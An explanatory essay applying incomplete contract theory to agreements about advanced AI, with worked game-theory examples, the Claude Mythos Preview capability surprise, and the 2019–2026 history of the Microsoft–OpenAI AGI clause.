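# Incomplete contract theory and AI agreements: what the parties can observe but cannot prove

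## Agreements that depend on what AI turns out to do

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how people, companies and governments design agreements, and which agreements hold up when one side would gain by backing out. Until the early 1980s, its formal models covered only contracts that specified what to do in every possible situation. Incomplete contract theory studies the contracts people actually sign, which have gaps. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart began the formal work on it in the summer of 1983, as Hart (2017) recalls in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the printed version of his Nobel lecture. Most early applications concerned firms buying from one another and investors financing new companies. The theory now also applies when companies or countries agree on what to do about advanced AI without knowing how capable it will become, or when.

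### Promises with an "if" in them

A contingent commitment is a promise whose content depends on which state of the world occurs. Economists use "state of the world" to mean everything about how things turned out that affects what the parties should do. Under crop insurance, for example, the insurer owes nothing after a good harvest and an agreed sum after hail. An AI agreement could take the same form. Two companies might agree that each may release its models as it pleases, unless one of those models turns out to be able to break into well-defended networks unaided. Both companies would then hold back any model with that ability until an outside body had examined it.

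A complete contract has a term for every state of the world, and even very ordinary contracts are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory to a different question, the relation between a designer and an AI system, but its account of why contracts have gaps holds generally. Its example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement has no term for a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or for peas that arrive rotten, though neither side meant to insist on delivery or payment in those cases.

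Some gaps in contracts arise because people fail to imagine a case, or judge that drafting a term for it would cost more than the term is worth. *Overcoming contractual incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2023) gives the example of a health authority that hires a group of doctors to look after hospital patients for a fixed budget. Fewer family doctors then come in to see their own patients, and the hired doctors' workload climbs. The parties knew that something like this might happen, but there were too many possible problems to list.

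Other gaps come from enforcement. A fact can be observable, meaning known to all the parties, without being verifiable, meaning provable to whoever must enforce the agreement, and a term that rests on an unprovable fact is hard to enforce in court. Parties also sometimes leave things out on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate then, or because they prefer that a judge or arbitrator fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a party with private knowledge of a missing contingency may also keep quiet, because asking for a term to cover it would reveal that knowledge. This matters a good deal in AI, where a company can know for months what an unreleased model can do while its negotiating partners have to guess.

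Gaps in a contract are costly even when everyone behaves lawfully. In the standard example, from Hart, a power plant is built next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. The contract has no term on ash, so the mine may be within its rights to deliver dirty coal, which is cheaper to dig. It can also demand a high price for switching to clean coal, because hauling coal from elsewhere would be expensive for the plant. Economists call it hold-up when one party exploits an investment the other has already sunk into the relationship.

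Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plant could buy a special boiler for 30 that saves 50 when it burns this mine's clean coal, after covering the mine's extra digging costs. Plant and mine together would gain 20. But once the plant has bought the boiler, the mine can refuse to supply clean coal until the two have bargained over the 50. If they split it evenly, the plant gets 25 and loses 5 overall. The plant's managers can work this out beforehand, so they don't buy the boiler, and the gain of 20 is lost. If the contract could require the boiler, the mine could pay part of its cost in advance. Hart's theory therefore needs an investment that the parties cannot properly specify in a contract, and his example is the choice of boiler.

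A company that rebuilds its products around another company's model is in the same position as the plant if their contract doesn't cover the arrival of a much stronger model. A country that slows its AI programme under an agreement may be in an even weaker position. The other side can reopen the terms after the country's researchers have taken other jobs and it has left data centres unbuilt. A country that fears this has a reason not to slow down in the first place.

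### A capability surprise: Claude Mythos Preview

A capability surprise occurs when an AI system can do something earlier or better than the parties to an agreement expected when they signed. The clearest recent case involves computer security. On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

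The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking and related abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, published by The Decoder, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend by a wide margin, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten tries. The simulated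 network had no active defenders, so the institute would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended one.

Within weeks people were arguing over how much had changed. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists were calmer than governments. On 11 June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished finding a flaw in software from exploiting a known flaw to make a program do what an attacker wants, two skills that the public argument had treated as one.

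Epoch AI's researchers found that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploiting software flaws. They combined about fifteen tests into one index, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. They could not tell whether it was also a jump in finding flaws. Records of severe flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use to people hunting for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

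People disagreed partly because they were judging different versions of the model. Anthropic had given testers an early version and later a much stronger one, and the early version was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests used to compare the two models were also nearly maxed out, so they could not show a large gap. But some of the disagreement remains even when everyone has the same facts. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that the model fit the existing trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed, but that it had still crossed a threshold at which AI's hacking abilities became frightening.

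If two AI companies had signed a contract in January 2026 requiring both to pause new releases after "a sudden leap in AI's ability to attack computer systems", by June they could have disagreed in good faith about whether the clause applied. One could have cited the seven months and the other curl, even though both agreed that something had happened in April. Epoch AI's interval runs from three months, which is hardly a leap, to thirteen, which surely is. The review would also have come too late for anyone who had to decide in April whether to pause. It appeared nine weeks after the announcement, when Anthropic had already released a modestly stronger successor.

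### Who signs, and who can enforce

Who would settle such a dispute depends on who signed the agreement. Companies can usually take a contract dispute to a court or an arbitrator, and where the contract has a gap, the outcome depends on what they can prove there. Companies can also make new terms after a capability surprise, as in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up in response to its own model. Anthropic gave eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, and it also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. In October 2026 it replaced this arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals, which also cover newer models.

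The main American agreement between AI companies and the government lacks the force of law, though such agreements can have it. In September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that its recommendations include internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology. In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, with minimum standards in force a month later. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no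 deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments covers what a company must do if its controls reveal a model far more capable than anyone expected.

No court can compel countries to keep their agreements. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, after presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that a week later neither government had explained how this would work. If one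 of them broke the promise, the other could protest, retaliate or walk away. Contracts between private parties sometimes depend on similar responses. Economists call these relational contracts, and the threat of ending a valuable relationship holds them together.

### Two countries and no court

A small game shows when that threat is enough. Two countries, A and B, each decide every year whether to limit their AI development. The numbers are made up, and higher is better. In each cell A's payoff comes first.

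| | B limits | B does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A does not limit** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither country can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the game lasts one year, it is not an equilibrium for both countries to limit, because either could move from 4 to 5 by defecting, which means dropping its limits while the other keeps them. It is an equilibrium for neither to limit, because a country that started to limit alone would fall from 2 to 0. Each country therefore does better by not limiting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

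A court that could enforce its rulings would solve this problem. If it fined a country 3 units for failing to limit, the 5 would shrink to 2 and the 2 to −1, and limiting would be the better choice in every case. Without a court, the countries have to rely on meeting again next year.

The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit of payoff a year from now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 4 next year is worth 3.6 today. The discount factor reflects both a party's patience and the chance that the game will continue. A government that expects the AI race to be decided within a few years has a low δ, even if it is patient about other things.

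Let both countries follow a simple rule: limit as long as both have always limited, and after any defection never limit again. A country that keeps to the rule gets 4 every year, worth 4/(1 − δ) in total. A country that defects gets 5 once and 2 in every year after that, worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

Defecting gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later year, and at δ = 1/3 those later losses are worth exactly 1 today. So fairly impatient countries can sustain the limits without a judge. Each country only has to see what the other did, not prove it, though a secret training run would go unpunished. Repetition makes mutual limits possible but does not guarantee them, because both countries never limiting is also an equilibrium.

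If a new model unexpectedly raises the payoff from defecting alone to 9 for one year, and every other payoff stays the same, defecting that year gains 5 at once and still loses 2 a year afterwards. The limits then survive only if δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. A country with δ = 0.6 would comfortably keep its word in ordinary years but break it in this one, and nothing in the game prevents that. Frydlinger and Hart raise the same worry about business relationships, asking what guarantees that their future value will outweigh short-run opportunism, "particularly in the presence of a major shock".

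The countries could instead sign an agreement that requires different conduct in a surprise year, or one with an escape clause, a provision that lets a party suspend its obligations for a time without breaching or ending the agreement. Either version needs some way to tell a real surprise from a pretended one. Otherwise, a country could declare a surprise in an ordinary year and collect 5 instead of 4, and its partner, left with 0, would soon stop limiting.

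## Seeing a fact and proving it to an outsider

To punish its rival in the game above, a country only had to be sure that the rival had stopped limiting. A court or an inspectorate needs evidence from somebody else. A fact is observable if all the parties know it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to the verifier, meaning whoever must enforce the agreement or rule on it. For example, two flatmates may both know which of them broke the oven, but if each blames the other and no camera recorded it, their landlord cannot tell who did it.

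The distinction between observable and verifiable facts slightly predates Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), where Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, believed it first appeared. Hart and Moore (1985), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, used the phrase "observable, but not verifiable" in a footnote and credited Holmström (1982) and Bull (1983). Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli (2003), in *Undescribable Contingencies*, also trace the term to Holmström. Grossman and Hart built a theory of the firm on the distinction. In their model, the managers of two firms each put work into the relationship, and each sees what the other has done, but neither could prove it to a judge. The contract therefore cannot reward the work, and the managers can usefully settle beforehand only who owns what.

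### A judge who can establish very little

Hart and Moore's 1988 model shows how this affects a contract. A buyer and a seller sign today for one unit of a good that the seller will deliver later. Suppose the seller is an AI company and the unit is a licence to its next model. Between signing and delivery, both learn v, the licence's value to the buyer, and c, the seller's cost of supplying it. They should trade whenever v is at least c. By then, neither can switch to another partner, because each has adapted its business to the other.

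If they end up in court, the judge can establish whether the trade took place, how much the buyer paid, and what messages the two exchanged beforehand, but not v or c. Hart and Moore justify this by treating v and c as private benefits and burdens of the managers, which never appear in the accounts. An AI company's c might include the research its staff could not do because customers were using the chips, and an auditor would struggle to put a figure on that.

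Leaving the messages aside, the contract can contain only two prices: p₁ if the licence changes hands and p₀ if it does not. The judge also cannot tell whose fault a failed trade was, so the contract cannot fine the one who walked away, and trade happens only if both want it. The buyer wants it when v − p₁ ≥ −p₀, and the seller wants it when p₁ − c ≥ p₀. Together these give

v ≥ p₁ − p₀ ≥ c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buyer owes 8 for the licence and nothing without it.

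| Worth to buyer (v) | Cost to seller (c) | Joint gain from trade | What happens at a price of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 7 | They trade |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | The seller refuses |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | The buyer refuses |

A price halfway between v and c would let the trade go ahead in the last two rows. Both parties know what that price would be, but they could not enforce it. When v is 12 and c is 5, the buyer can tell the judge that the licence is worth only 6, the seller can reply that it costs 11 to supply, and the judge cannot check either figure. The parties can still change the price by letter before delivery, and most of the paper is about how much such letters help.

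The model also assumes that v and c follow from the state of the world, which is public, so a judge can observe it too. Hart and Moore argue that the contract still cannot depend directly on the state, because the state includes too many things for the parties to describe in advance, such as input prices, exchange rates, and the chance of a strike or war. Even if the parties could describe it all, they might not know how it translates into v and c until they had worked together for some time. Two AI companies, for example, could name every public test of a model and still not know which score makes the licence worth 12 and which makes it worth 7.

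### Four reasons a term is missing

So when someone says that a contract "can't depend on" a fact, the problem may be any of four, which call for different remedies.

| Obstacle | Do both parties know the fact when it matters? | Can they prove it to the verifier? | Could they have written it down when they signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Unverifiable fact | Yes | No | Yes |
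| Indescribable contingency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unforeseen contingency | Yes | Yes | No, because it occurred to neither |

**Private knowledge.** Two companies agree to pause if either one's model reaches a certain level of danger. One finds in an internal test that its model has reached that level, but the other is not told. A better-worded pause term would not help, because the second company does not know that the term applies. It needs a right to inspect, such as a place for its staff on the testing team. Hart and Moore distinguish this case from incompleteness in the strict sense, where the parties may have all the same information, though they acknowledge that the two overlap considerably.

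**Unverifiable facts.** Now suppose engineers from both companies work with the model for three months and all conclude that it does the job of their best researchers. Two years later, a large payment between the companies depends on whether that was true. One company's witnesses repeat what they thought at the time, while the other's now say the model was impressive but needed constant supervision. Both sides know which account is true, but the arbitrator does not, so the fact is unverifiable.

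Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, warns that economists who call a fact "observable but nonverifiable" tend to assume more than the words imply, namely that no procedure could induce the parties to tell the judge what they know. If the fact still affects what the parties want, a procedure called a message game can usually reveal it, for instance by making people pay extra for the option they claim to prefer. Message games fail when the fact no longer affects anyone's choices. Tirole's example is good work an employee did in the past that has no bearing on the future. A message game might therefore reveal how much a company's current model is worth to a customer, but not how carefully the company tested a model it has since retired.

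**Indescribable contingencies.** Companies might agree not to sell any model that turns out to be able to manipulate its users. A judge shown ten conversations may sort them without much trouble, but it is far harder to write down beforehand what separates manipulation from good advice or ordinary charm. Al-Najjar and colleagues compare such cases to Justice Potter Stewart's 1964 US Supreme Court opinion, in which he declined to define hard-core pornography but said he knew it when he saw it. This problem differs from that of an unverifiable fact, where the judge cannot tell afterwards what happened. Al-Najjar and colleagues assume that the judge can verify everything afterwards, but that the parties cannot describe the contingency in advance.

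In their model a state of the world is an endless list of yes-or-no features, and a contract can mention only finitely many of them. They construct an event Z for which

P(Z | A) = P(Z)

for every event A that a contract could describe. In other words, however many features the contract lists, knowing them does not change the odds of Z at all. A hundred coin tosses give the flavour. Whether the number of heads is even is a perfectly definite fact, but someone who has seen ninety-nine of the tosses still has only an even chance of guessing it. With coins, the hundredth toss settles the matter. In the model there are always more features to come. When two people want to insure each other and Z is the only risk they face, Al-Najjar and colleagues find that the best contract they can write is no contract.

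This extreme result depends on unusual mathematics. The probabilities must break the standard rule for adding up infinitely many separate events, and the states must be few enough to number one by one. Al-Najjar and colleagues argue that no model could produce their result without both features. Two of them had shown in 1994 that, in a more conventional setting, a long enough description can come as close as the parties like to what they mean. The conventional setting looks like the better guide for AI agreements. A ten-page definition of manipulation would catch more cases than a one-page definition but still miss some.

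**Unforeseen contingencies.** Suppose several countries cap the computing power used to train a model, and a laboratory then finds that it can gain just as much by letting an ordinary model work far longer on each answer. If none of the negotiators foresaw this, the treaty has no provision for it, and better evidence or wording would not have supplied one.

Tirole denies that this can happen to parties who are rational in the economist's sense. He argues that they may be unable to describe what is coming, but they can foresee how it might affect their payoffs, which is enough for many purposes. For example, a customer and a laboratory who cannot describe the laboratory's future invention can still number the possible techniques 1 to n and agree that at most one will be worth anything. Their contract lets the laboratory describe a technique once it exists, and the customer then either takes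 it at a price fixed in advance or declines and pays nothing. If the two will not renegotiate afterwards, they do as well as if they had been able to describe the invention in the original contract.

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives the general version, known as the irrelevance theorem. If the parties can put probabilities on their possible future payoffs, being unable to describe the physical circumstances does not make their contract less effective. Maskin says nearly all the models in the literature meet the theorem's conditions, but it does not solve the problem of facts that the parties cannot prove. He also concedes that it may be too much to expect real people to forecast their payoffs.

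That is a large concession for AI. Even with Claude Mythos Preview's test results, Epoch AI could only roughly estimate how far ahead of trend the model was. Negotiators have much less to go on when they must estimate, years in advance, how likely such jumps are and what each would be worth to them. But Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to learn things they cannot yet imagine and who take that prospect into account when they act. A negotiator like that might well give something up to get a clause that reopens negotiations when something strange happens.

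### Provable to whom, and how surely

The same fact can be verifiable to one audience and not to another. Sanchirico and Triantis (2008), in *Evidentiary Arbitrage*, treat verifiability as a matter of what it costs to prove something to a court, and they worry about fabricated evidence. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, add that courts learn facts only indirectly, through proxies that the parties choose to present.

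More precisely, a fact is verifiable to a particular verifier at a particular standard of proof if the parties can and will produce evidence that convinces the verifier to that standard when the fact is true, but cannot do so when it is false.

Suppose inspectors spend a week with a model and report that it has crossed an agreed line. Before reading the report, a judge and a rival government each think a crossing is as likely as not. Both believe the inspectors would report a real crossing 90% of the time. The judge thinks they would report one 10% of the time if there had been none, so the report leaves her 90% sure. The government suspects the inspectors of favouring the other side and thinks they would report a crossing 60% of the time even without one, so the report leaves it 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, sure. If the agreement requires 75% confidence, the fact is verifiable to the judge but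 not to the government. If it requires only that the crossing be more likely than not, as in an ordinary civil case, the fact is verifiable to both.

Inspectors may be surer of a fact than a judge. They can run the model, ask it for things that no one wants read out in open court, and assess the answers with their own expertise. A judge usually has to choose between two paid experts. Tirole notes that judges may lack the background to follow what the parties tell them, may not put in the effort to understand a case, and may even collude with one side. Hart and Moore, by contrast, assume that courts are honest, because appeals can take a case through several courts and bribing them all is harder than bribing a single named third party. By that reasoning, a small standing panel on AI whose decisions cannot be appealed would be easier to bribe than the courts.

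The parties have some control over these problems. Al-Najjar and colleagues observe that when a lot of money depends on whether a court can tell two cases apart, someone will pay to make that possible. Parties can also agree in advance who must prove what, and how convincingly, as in the commercial contracts that Scott and Triantis examine. Two AI companies could agree that once a model passes a certain test, its developer must show that it is safe to release, rather than the other company having to show that it is not. The evidence would be the same, but if neither company could prove its case, that would now count against the developer.

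### When countries are their own judges

When two countries can punish each other directly, neither has to prove to an outsider a fact that both know. Employers and workers can be in a similar position. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) assume that a court can establish only what an employer paid and whether the worker was employed there. Any other promise, such as a customary bonus for good work, then holds only if both sides want to keep it.

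Outsiders matter again when the rival's punishment is too weak to deter a breach on its own. In the surprise year of the earlier game, a country with δ = 0.6 breaks its word to gain 5 at once, because its later losses of 2 a year are worth only 3 today. Suppose other countries would impose sanctions that add another 2 a year to its losses. The future loss is then worth 6 today, and the country keeps its word. But the others will act only if they are convinced that it cheated. If the country thinks the chance of that is q, its expected loss is 3 + 3q, so it keeps its word only if q is at least two thirds. It may therefore cheat when its rival can see the breach but other countries would doubt it.

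Third countries are the verifier here, even though nobody appointed them. The injured country may also have to persuade its own legislature, if leaving the agreement has serious downsides. The accused country knows whether it cheated, but it also has to recognise the response as punishment. If it mistakes the response for a fresh breach, it may retaliate.

### Leaks, spies and late proof

Suppose an employee of one AI company leaks a test result to another, showing a model well past the level at which both had agreed to pause. Hart and Moore assume that nobody can forge a message, but that a recipient can sometimes deny having received one. He can deny receiving ordinary post, but not a telegram if the telegraph company keeps a copy. A leaked file meets neither standard, and the first company can call it a forgery or say the test was run with the wrong settings. In court this may not matter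 much, because the rival can ask the judge to order the original records, so the leak is useful even if no one believes the leaked copy. Between countries nobody can give that order, so the injured country learns what to suspect but has little to show anyone else.

A fact learned through espionage may not count as "observable" even when both countries know it. Suppose one country learns from a source inside a laboratory that its rival has secretly trained a forbidden model. Both countries know about the model, but the rival does not know that it has been found out. Al-Najjar and colleagues take "observable" to include common knowledge, meaning that each side also knows that the other knows, and that is missing here. The first country can stop limiting its own AI development, but unless it explains why, it looks like the one that broke the agreement. Explaining may get the source imprisoned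 or killed. The country could show the evidence in confidence to inspectors it trusts. Better still, if the inspectors have the right to choose where they go, it could suggest which building to visit and let them find their own proof.

Sometimes proof of a breach does arrive, but years late. In the game above, the limits survived the surprise year because sanctions of 2 a year, starting the next year, were worth 3 today, and the agreement needed at least 2. If proof takes one year longer, the same sanctions are worth 1.8 and the agreement fails. A single fine paid five years after the breach would have to be about 26 to be worth 2 today, more than six times the 4 that a country earns each year by keeping its word. By then, it may also no longer matter to anyone's next decision whether there was a breach, and in that case, by Tirole's argument, no message game will get the parties to reveal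 it. The case would rest on records kept at the time, such as dated test results, chip orders or a data centre's electricity bills.

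## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft funded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under a contract worth billions of dollars. From 2019 to April 2026, the contract provided that some of Microsoft's rights would end if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

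The companies rewrote the clause in 2023 and 2025 and dropped it in 2026. Each version relied on a different device.

| Version | Trigger | Who decided | What followed | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not cover the new technology | One party's discretion |
| 2023 terms | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board, by most accounts | Microsoft could lose access to later models | A proxy |
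| 28 October 2025 | AGI, once OpenAI declared it | An independent expert panel | Revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights would end | An outside verifier |
| 27 April 2026 | None | Nobody | Payments run through 2030, up to a cap, and the licence through 2032 | No contingency on capability |

### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

OpenAI (2019) announced on 22 July that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and that OpenAI would license Microsoft "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The announcement described AGI as something like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach, a description that would be hard to apply in court. The contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines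 AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had used almost the same words in its 2018 Charter, a public statement of its mission.

The wording suits a mission statement better than a contract. The Reuters column *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, published shortly before the clause disappeared, raises the questions of which humans the system must outperform and whether anyone could measure this before the system was in wide use. For instance, a law that kept AI out of hospitals would reduce the share of valuable work it did without making it less capable. The value of many jobs is also hard to quantify.

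The contract dealt with this by giving OpenAI's board sole authority to declare AGI, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025), which describes the terms that came to light in July 2025. This authority was close to what Hart calls a control right, the right to decide matters an agreement leaves open. The board could always settle the question, but OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that AGI had been reached.

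Ticong mentions no way for Microsoft to appeal. American courts generally expect a party with discretion under a contract to use it in good faith, so a lawsuit would probably have depended on whether the directors honestly believed their declaration. Microsoft could have looked for evidence in minutes and emails, but bad faith would have been hard to prove if the directors had a reasonable argument that AGI had been achieved.

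Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording through OpenAI's web pages in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* and writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. Ticong reports that Microsoft could have kept the models it already had and would have risked losing only later ones.

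Either loss would have harmed Microsoft more each year, because it was building its own products on OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the trial that investing had been a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford a supercomputer for each company, so it took scarce chips away from its own AI teams, and it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reported. Ticong adds that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI by itself. Microsoft was in much the same position as the power plant beside the coal mine. This dependence helped OpenAI even without a declaration of AGI, because the possibility of one strengthened its bargaining position whenever the two companies negotiated.

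The trial did not test the definition of AGI. According to The Information, the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case". OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late.

### 2023: a hundred billion dollars

In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that the two companies had agreed on a second definition of AGI in 2023. Under this definition, OpenAI would reach AGI once it had a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits (Maxwell 2024, *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’*). The definition uses a proxy, a verifiable quantity that the parties write into an agreement in place of what matters to them.

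Auditors verify profits every year, but the trigger was the ability to generate the profits, which need not show up in any accounts. OpenAI could have offered a forecast and Microsoft could have hired an economist to attack it, leaving a judge to choose between two paid experts again. Had the parties written "has earned" instead, an accountant could have settled the matter, but perhaps years too late. A company that spends all its revenue on chips might never report the profit. And with enough years and customers, a company could earn $100 billion from software that no one would call AGI.

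The $100 billion figure seems to have come from the investors' contracts. Willison quotes The Information as reporting that this was roughly the most profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to in total. That gives the trigger some logic, because if OpenAI had actually earned that much, it could have paid those investors in full before ending Microsoft's rights to its technology. If the trigger required only a system capable of earning that much, Microsoft might have lost its rights before it received the money.

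The cap was also set to grow. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment, with a footnote that raised the figure by 20% a year from 2025, enough to double it in about four years. If the AGI threshold followed the cap, it would have become harder to meet every year, even with no change in the technology.

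It is also unclear how far the profit test limited OpenAI's board. The Information wrote that AGI would arrive "only when" the systems could generate the profits, which would have stopped the board from declaring it earlier. Ticong describes two separate triggers, a board declaration or the profit threshold, under which the board could have declared AGI without meeting the profit test.

### October 2025: a panel of experts

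OpenAI was by then trying to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and it wanted Microsoft's support. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft had backed the change and received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

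The panel fixed the worst defect of the 2019 contract, which was that OpenAI could decide for itself whether it had reached AGI. But OpenAI's announcement did not give the definition the panel would apply, name its members, or specify how certain they had to be. The 2023 profit figure is very unlikely to have survived unchanged, because it was based on the maximum return Microsoft could receive under its caps, and the restructuring removed those caps.

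Only OpenAI could start the process, but it had little reason to withhold a declaration, because it would be glad to see the end of nearly everything that would end at AGI. It did have a reason to declare AGI even when the panel would probably disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verified declaration would save OpenAI 30 in payments to Microsoft, while a rejected one would lose it 1 in fees and embarrassment. OpenAI would then gain on average from declaring AGI whenever it thought the panel had more than a 1 in 31 chance of agreeing. OpenAI mentioned no charge for a failed declaration in its announcement.

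The October terms gave the AGI clause a better verifier but greatly reduced what depended on AGI. They removed most of the clause's original purpose, which in 2019 was to keep AGI outside Microsoft's licence. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or sooner if the panel verified AGI. The revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights also still depended on AGI, but both were ordinary commercial terms.

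### April 2026: dates and a cap

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding, including a large investment from Amazon. In a joint statement published that day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the October terms still stood. A line Willison quotes from the statement confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, though the clause ended two months later.

OpenAI (2026) set out the new terms on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft at the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The text, which Microsoft also posted, never mentions AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026),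 a firm that analyses Microsoft for its customers, both took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

Under these terms, nobody has to decide whether a system is AGI, so the companies have nothing left to dispute about it. The drawback is that their obligations stay the same whatever happens. If OpenAI built a system in 2028 that could do most office work, Microsoft's licence would cover it, and no published term would require either company to do anything differently.

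The cap partly restores a contingency, because the payments end early if OpenAI's revenue is high enough. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share of revenue that OpenAI pays as 20%, so if the cap counts only payments made since the change, OpenAI will reach it after $190 billion in revenue. A leap in what its models can do would probably raise revenue and end the payments early, much as a declaration of AGI would have done. But an auditor can certify revenue, and OpenAI would have to earn the money to end the payments early.

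### Did the clause fail because nobody could prove AGI?

That is the natural reading, and a Reuters column comes close to it. The column calls the trigger neither concrete nor easily observable and, like Al-Najjar and colleagues, cites Justice Stewart's remark about obscenity. It compares the clause with early catastrophe bonds, in which investors take on the risk of a disaster in return for regular payments. Vague terms led to a five-year legal fight after a 2008 hurricane, and the bonds have since moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place.

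But Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about what counted as AGI, so "unverifiable", which implies that both sides know something they cannot prove, is not quite the right word. Late in 2025 Altman told a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Nadella had dismissed such claims as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said that the real test was the world economy growing at 10% a year. Because they were applying different tests to largely the same models, a judge like Stewart, who could recognise AGI on sight, would not have settled their argument.

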